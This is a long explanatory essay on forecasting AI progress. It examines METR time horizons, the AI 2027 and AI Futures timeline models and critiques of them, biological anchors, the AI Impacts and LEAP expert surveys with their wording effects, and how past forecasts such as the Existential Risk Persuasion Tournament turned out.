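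In its November update, METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks address the ceiling, but they are expensive to time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

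### When each doubling is faster than the last

A constant doubling time is an assumption too. METR tested a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either. Forecasters, however, care about what happens after the data end. If AI systems eventually handle tasks of any length, the horizon becomes infinite, while a curve with a constant doubling time stays finite at every date.

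The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 included two main possibilities, each with a probability of roughly 40%. In one, the time horizon's doubling time stayed constant apart from the effects of AI speeding up research. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI system able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. Each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon such a system would need. Lifland chose ten years, and another forecaster chose a month and a half.

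A computational physicist, writing online under a pseudonym, went through the model's code and published a long critique. Its main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes *D* and each one after it takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take:

*D* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As *n* grows, this approaches but never exceeds 10 × *D*. The model's central value for *D* was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The critic pointed out that the model would still give a date before 2030 with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a target of a trillion years.

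The table applies the formula to the model's starting value, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and to an absurd one of 15 nanoseconds.

| Start | Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | one work-month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes | ten work-years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | one work-month | 203 months | 45 months |
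| 15 nanoseconds | ten work-years | 234 months | 45 months |

The absurd start delays the work-month by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 16 months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, the forecast therefore depends surprisingly little on the measured ability of today's AI systems and a great deal on the 10% speedup per doubling. If each doubling were 5% faster instead, reaching the ten-year target from the 15-minute start would take 51 months rather than 37. Yet the original model treated both the 10% and the starting horizon as exactly known.

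A reader who entered 15 nanoseconds into the model's code found that the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date (the mode) was still mid-2026. This example shows why a forecast's mode can be a poor guide.

The critic also thought the reasons for acceleration were weak. One was that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. This may not be true of language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Another was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but that could equally reflect a one-off boost or a move to a faster, constant rate. A third was that companies had been releasing their models sooner after training them, but the critic showed that adjusting for this makes recent growth look slower.

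Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They dropped the argument about release delays, promised to correct a misleading graph and paid the critic $500. Lifland accepted that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary but found the critic's alternative less plausible. He argued that a forecast must include important factors even when there are no data on them, and that critics should offer a better model. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He said the chance would be lower without any built-in acceleration, but still above 10%.

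This supports the claim that early arrival is a serious possibility, but it gives less support to the exact distribution. Another reader objected that the adjustable inputs seemed tuned to match what the forecasters already believed. Lifland said he had tried to avoid that but had probably done it to some extent, and that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the model. He also said the model was part of why Kokotajlo moved his date later, so its output did not simply reflect its makers' opinions. Anchoring is still a risk, because a forecaster who adjusts the inputs until the output looks right will end up with the date they had in mind at the start.

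### Biological anchors

Before anyone had measured time horizons, the most influential models of AI timelines started from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed by comparison with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. (These anchors are reference points for an estimate and have nothing to do with the psychological bias.)

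| Basis for the computation needed | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| What a human brain does from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| The same, on tasks lasting weeks or years | 15% |
| Training a network about as complex as the human genome | 10% |
| All the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10% |
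| None of these | 10% |

The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations for a human childhood to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. Cotra then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would spend more. For each anchor, she calculated the probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by a given year, then averaged these probabilities using the weights. The report is therefore an explicit mixture of hypotheses, and a reader who thinks the evolution anchor deserves a weight of 30% can use that number instead and see how the forecast changes.

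Her median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she adopted a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Her milestone has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but at least one of its assumed rates of progress now looks too slow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, later estimated about eight months for language models. Weighting the anchors differently could not have corrected this mistake, because they all relied on similar assumptions about algorithms.

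### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model combines computing power with measurements of what AI systems can do. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

The central quantity in the model is effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and adopts algorithms that need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require, and the model simulates when the leading company will have that much.

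The simulation includes a feedback loop. Better AI systems write more of the code for AI research, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Those algorithms raise effective compute, which leads to still better AI systems. The supply of computing power for experiments limits how fast the loop can run. In August 2026 the team added another delay, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits from a better algorithm.

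The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the requirement. The forecaster chose the horizon that an automated coder would have, and the model converted it into effective compute. Nobody knows what that horizon should be. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, which would bring the date forward by about six months if horizons kept doubling every four months.

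The shape of the curve matters even more. A researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper points out, in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026), that changing a single input to the AI Futures Model can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. This input controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, and there is little data to set it. The critic had found the same weakness in the earlier model.

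Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and add two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster these companies' software engineers work with AI than without it.

They also give a simpler version of the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

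Because the calculation is so simple, we can change one input at a time:

| Changed input | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

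The first two changes show that the present uplift is poorly known. METR thought its study underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate it. A constant overestimate would distort the trend less than the level, but it would still make the starting point too high.

The three methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the requirement for an automated coder. They share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power and feedback, and the same people chose the inputs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

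Each of the three forecasters also weights the methods differently and adjusts the result for factors outside the model. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is November 2027, and he gives a 90% chance of it arriving by April 2030. Halstead's corresponding dates are January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's are January 2030 and October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a pause or a law that slowed them down would make the dates later.

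### Uncertainty inside a model and doubt about it

When forecasters run a model thousands of times with different inputs, the spread of dates shows how uncertain the answer is if the model is right, but not the chance that the model is wrong. Kwa and colleagues resampled their tasks, attempts and AI models to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one work-month. Their 80% range was only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which the range includes.

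Some of their own results give an idea of how large those differences could be. Contractors they asked to fix problems in METR's own software took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A company's own engineers are more like the maintainers, and horizons measured against them could be 5 to 18 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, reaching a given horizon would then take 9 to 17 months longer.

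AI systems' abilities also vary by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, for science questions, mathematics contests and software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the November 2026 update, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A system that takes over AI research would need the kind of judgement required to design such tests, though an automated coder may not.

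Critics think such gaps undermine the whole approach. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. The METR author who listed the method's limitations partly answers this by noting that a bias affecting all tasks equally changes every horizon but not the doubling time. But he adds that most of the longest tasks have no human completion times. If METR has misjudged their lengths, it may have misjudged the recent acceleration too.

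The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, which challenges the trend's rate of growth as well as its level. But four months at one company is a short record, and which tasks employees give an AI system depends on habit and trust as well as on its ability.

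Outside checks could help settle such disputes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential models of AI progress and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as others already do for climate models. They see predictive value in some of the inputs, such as trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware.

Until then, forecasters can include the chance that a model is wrong as one more term in the mixture. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2028. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is broadly right, and would put the chance of arrival by that date at 20% if it is wrong. Their forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If better measurements raised the model's figure to 99% but gave no new reason to trust the model, the forecast would rise only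 to 67%.

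## Expert surveys and the effect of the question's wording

Most models of AI progress use inputs chosen by a few people, while surveys gather the judgements of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom have never built such a model. Surveys show how much experts disagree, but even a large group can share the same mistake.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2047 median for HLMI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues.

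AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey round, which participants answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio dates the publication of the results to September 2026.

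The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability for HLMI and for full automation of labour. AI Impacts asks about the two separately.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
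| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 HLMI median as 2059, in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and some accounts still use that figure.)

Between the 2016 and 2024 rounds, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, and 13 of those years came between 2022 and 2023. Reports on the survey often give the time remaining instead, which fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. That drop includes the eight years that passed between the two rounds.

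AI Impacts thinks its latest sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. Researchers at these companies see new systems first, though they also have commercial reasons to expect fast progress.

The falling response rate is another concern. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary by AI Impacts' lead researcher, suspected that people who worry little about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. The organisers compared groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but they could only compare characteristics they could look up, and nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply think about AI timelines.

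The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published. If METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, it doubled about five times during that period.

### Turning answers into one distribution

Each survey respondent gives only three points on a probability distribution, such as the years by which they think HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then aggregate the curves into a combined forecast.

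AI Impacts fits gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at 0% today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers control each curve's shape, which is usually not enough to match three points exactly, so the fitted curve only approximates the person's answers. In 2023, AI Impacts fitted 1,714 such curves for HLMI, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. This is the mixture formula with equally weighted respondents in place of hypotheses.

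Suppose three respondents think HLMI is 50% likely within 10, 20 and 100 years, and that each of their curves is the simplest gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival each year stays the same until HLMI arrives. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 23 years, close to the middle respondent's answer and far from 43 years, the mean of the three answers. Averaging the curves therefore keeps one very late answer from moving the median decades later, as happened to the mean in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

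The late end of the curve is much less robust. In this example it reaches 90% after about 175 years, and by then nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the respondent who said 100. The 90% date of a combined forecast may therefore reflect the views of a small minority of respondents.

Analysts could reasonably choose another family of curves, another measure of how well a curve fits, or the median probability in each year instead of the mean. Adamczewski argues that analysts have to make these choices before they can report any "survey forecast".

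### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probability version, respondents give the year by which HLMI will be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. In the fixed-year version, they give the probability that HLMI will exist within a stated number of years.

The two versions of the question should produce consistent answers, but they don't. In 2016, respondents asked how many years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

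To compare these answers, we extend the second one to 50%. A forecast that reaches 30% after 40 years reaches 50% after about 78 years on the simplest gamma curve, or about 61 years on one that starts more slowly. The change of wording therefore moved the typical forecast by about 20 to 40 years. This conversion is rough because it treats a median answer as one person's forecast.

A weakness of the fixed-year version is that respondents who give a low probability for every year they are asked about don't say when they expect HLMI to become more likely than not. Analysts get that date from a fitted curve, so it depends on which curve they choose. AI Impacts pools both versions in its headline figure, so the published median combines answers to two questions that get different responses.

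### Every task and every occupation

The other wording effect is larger and has appeared in every round. HLMI covers every task, while full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. In the latest round, however, respondents' forecast for full automation was 56 years later than their forecast for HLMI.

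AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different respondents got the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The inconsistency is in the respondents' combined answers, and AI Impacts would not have found it if it had asked everyone only about HLMI.

One possible explanation is that respondents take full automation to include economic deployment, even though the survey defines it by what machines could be built to do and tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues misread the definition this way in their review, writing that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing a review can make this mistake, respondents working through a long questionnaire probably can too.

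Before the full-automation question, people also estimate when machines could take over particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and are asked to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question does not. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

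AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 round as "a very large survey full of contradictions". From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI median came one year closer while the full-automation median moved 26 years further away. If both questions measured a single opinion about how fast AI is progressing, the medians should have moved in the same direction.

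Nevertheless, people usually quote the HLMI date of 2042. *2022 AI expert survey results* acknowledges that this headline forecast is biased because it leaves out the later answers about full automation.

Changing the milestone can also produce much earlier dates. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This was a small media poll taken almost two years after the AI Impacts answers, so it differs from that survey in more than the definition. But some respondents were clearly thinking of something far less capable than machines that beat people at every task.

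### Anchoring or different readings

The evidence only partly supports calling all of these effects anchoring, even though the forecast changes with the numbers and ideas that come first.

The fixed-year question mentions years within the next few decades. If those years pulled people's expected dates towards them, this version should produce earlier forecasts than the fixed-probability version, but it produces later ones. More plausibly, the wording affects the probabilities people have in mind. The fixed-probability version asks for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely, which suggests that such a year exists and is worth naming. Someone asked for a probability may start from zero, the natural default for something that has never happened, and not move far enough away from it.

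AI Impacts changed the form of the answer and the numbers in the question at the same time, so its comparison can't separate these explanations. To isolate anchoring, it could keep the fixed-year form and ask one group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 50 and 100 years. Both groups would give a probability for 20 years, and any difference would come from the other years in the question.

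Different readings of the definitions seem to be the better explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, since the wording differs and at least some careful readers take the two to mean different things. Anchoring may add to the gap. A respondent who has just given 2090 for the last occupation cannot consistently give an earlier year for all occupations. Following that constraint is logical rather than biased, but if the first estimate was a careless guess, the second will reflect the same error.

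### Whether researchers changed their minds

The HLMI medians of 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042 come from survey rounds with different respondents, so they don't necessarily show that individual forecasters keep under-reacting. The median can move because individuals revised their forecasts, because people with earlier dates entered the field, or because a different part of the field replied.

Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI in 2035 and half expect it in 2060, and none changes their mind. If the first group becomes more willing to answer surveys, the median falls by up to 25 years. Expanding the survey from two venues to six could have had a similar effect between 2022 and 2023, when the largest shift occurred. It can't explain the later five-year shift, because AI Impacts used the same six venues again.

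The martingale test does not work on median dates. Also, four survey rounds contain only three revisions, and the same news affected all three.

The longer record is less consistent than the AI Impacts series, and expert dates haven't simply been getting earlier since people began collecting them. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2050. That is about the same as the AI Impacts median from 2024, although the earlier survey used an easier milestone, since AI only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and its respondents came from other communities.

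In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had taken part in 2016, in what they believed was the first survey to recontact respondents about AI progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a combined forecast of 2060 for human-level AI, almost unchanged, and newly invited researchers gave similar answers to those in the original survey. But many of the questions had also changed, including the definition of the milestone, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so the new wording could have offset a real change in respondents' views.

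### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids part of this problem. It asks the same people new questions about AI every month or so. The panel includes 339 experts, a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public.

Not everyone on LEAP's panel answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025) reports on 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP therefore surveys a much broader group than AI Impacts does, including people who study how slowly new technology spreads.

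Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to find out what panellists think will cause the fast or slow progress they expect. Such explanations are useful because two people who both forecast 2045 may agree on little else.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if each expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 10 years and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the variances add, so the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 14 years. Someone who consulted a single expert would see only half of that variance, even if the expert was honest about their uncertainty.

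Most of the experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. Portfolio reports that the public expected even slower progress than the experts did in 71% of forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public said 10%.

### A question about other people's answers

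One LEAP question shows how a survey's organisers can lose track of what they asked. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers in its report as the probabilities that people gave to the scenarios. It wrote that the average member of the public assigned a 26% chance to rapid progress, compared with 23% for experts. An online critic objected to this interpretation in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the physicist and blogger titotal worked through the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

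An expected share of votes is not a probability. Consider an invented panellist who thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely but expects the panel to disagree whatever happens:

| Progress by 2030 | Probability | Share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" | Probability × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Rapid | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.5% |

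This panellist should answer about 20%, twice their actual probability of rapid progress. Another panellist who was certain of moderate progress, and expected the same disagreement, would also answer 20%. So would someone who misread the question and thought rapid progress was 20% likely. The institute didn't ask how each panellist expected the votes to divide in each scenario, so it couldn't recover the probabilities from the answers.

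Titotal thought many respondents had probably misread the question, since it was long and complicated and did not remind them what they were estimating. If most of them misread it, the published figures may be close to their real probabilities by accident.

The critic also objected that even "slow progress" described systems close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no scenario that fit their view. A member of the LEAP team replied that the "best match" condition covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities. The institute quickly agreed that its report should have mentioned that condition.

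The institute later corrected the report to describe what the question had asked, but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. It used the unusual format because no measurement can settle whether progress has been "moderate", but it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score everyone's prediction of them. Titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored, which would keep people's beliefs about AI apart from their beliefs about the panel.

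### LEAP's timelines

LEAP's question about AGI also defines its milestone by a panel vote, though here people do give a probability. The milestone is AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

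The assumption matters because an expert who held both of the median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, so that expert's overall median would be later than 2050. Comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts date of 2042 therefore understates the difference.

LEAP's later date is surprising, because its milestone leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes, and its panellists answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, following further rapid progress. The economists and policy researchers on the panel may be more cautious than people who publish at machine-learning conferences, or panellists may expect a majority to take years to agree that AGI has arrived. Asking the AI Impacts sample LEAP's question, or LEAP's panel the HLMI question, would show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the wording.

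In the same wave, the institute repeated an earlier question for the first time. It asked panellists to revisit their predictions from the summer of 2025 about how AI would affect society by 2040. One revision per person cannot show whether anyone updates too slowly, but if LEAP keeps repeating questions in the same words, researchers will be able to follow individual forecasters instead of comparing successive groups.

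## How past AI forecasts have turned out

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, including those about test scores, company revenues and AI winning a mathematics medal, but forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet. AI's abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected, while some predictions expected effects on jobs and the economy too soon.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and answered shorter-range questions on the same subjects. Just over half were superforecasters and most of the rest specialized in one of the risks, but only about 30 were AI experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives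 80 superforecasters in the text, but the results table has answers from 88.)

Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanging written arguments and revising their forecasts over four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters are a small community who often talk to each other, and they did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters.

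The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion did little to narrow such gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be embarrassed by a result. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern would also appear if those people expected the danger to arrive late.

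Participants offered more ordinary reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalls that the organisers spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions (the institute counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates). He also says that many superforecasters took recent AI progress for the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, blamed slow comment threads and hastily written notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

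The institute then gave a smaller group more time. Of its 22 members, some put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged, as the institute's research director explains in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together. They expected the best one to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point.

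### Accuracy on the questions with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

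But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

The AI questions went worse than the rest. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

| Question | Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
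| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Score well above expectations | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Score well above expectations | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Score well above expectations | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

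If these are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many unrelated questions. Both groups averaged less than that, and the superforecasters were much further below it.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts' greater optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters on both climate technologies, though it had made them more accurate on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect specialists' enthusiasm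 for their own field rather than superior knowledge of it.

### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's scorecard

The institute's later panel, LEAP, started after ChatGPT's release, so its members had seen much more of what language models could do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

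| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, best score | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, best score | On average well below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Mostly 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
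| Work tasks done with AI's help | Mostly 4% by end of 2025 | Not stated, but his range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | No directly comparable figure | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have all but solved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. Only about a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on them by 2030.

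Two of the comparisons need care. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so the latest scores come from a different version of the test. But the corrections can't explain the whole miss. If every faulty problem had been impossible to solve, a system that solved 94% of the others would still have scored about 55%, far above Todd's 32%. The time horizon question came from the wave of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, two months after AI had reached the level most panellists expected for December, so some panellists may have been forecasting something that had already happened.

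LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Its experts gave this a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027, and notes that the median AI Impacts respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what Todd says appears to be a solution to one of the problems, though mathematicians may need several years to validate it.

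Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For three of Todd's own five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He chose what to compare and was judging his own predictions, so his ranking deserves less trust than the institute's scores.

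Forecasters did much better in another exercise, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. OpenAI's o3 had recently raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so these forecasters could extrapolate from that jump.

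### Two mistakes Todd found in his own forecasts

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower AI progress than occurred. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to its earlier rate. He also often placed his forecast halfway between the two rates, but the faster trend continued.

Suppose a time horizon of one hour might double every four months or every seven. After 16 months it will be 16 hours on the fast trend and about 5 on the slow one. A forecaster who splits the difference in doublings will say 9 hours, which matches neither trend. This can be a sensible central estimate for someone who can't choose between the trends, if the stated range includes both 5 and 16 hours. When the outcome falls outside the range, as it did for Todd's two worst forecasts, the range was too narrow even if the central estimate was reasonable.

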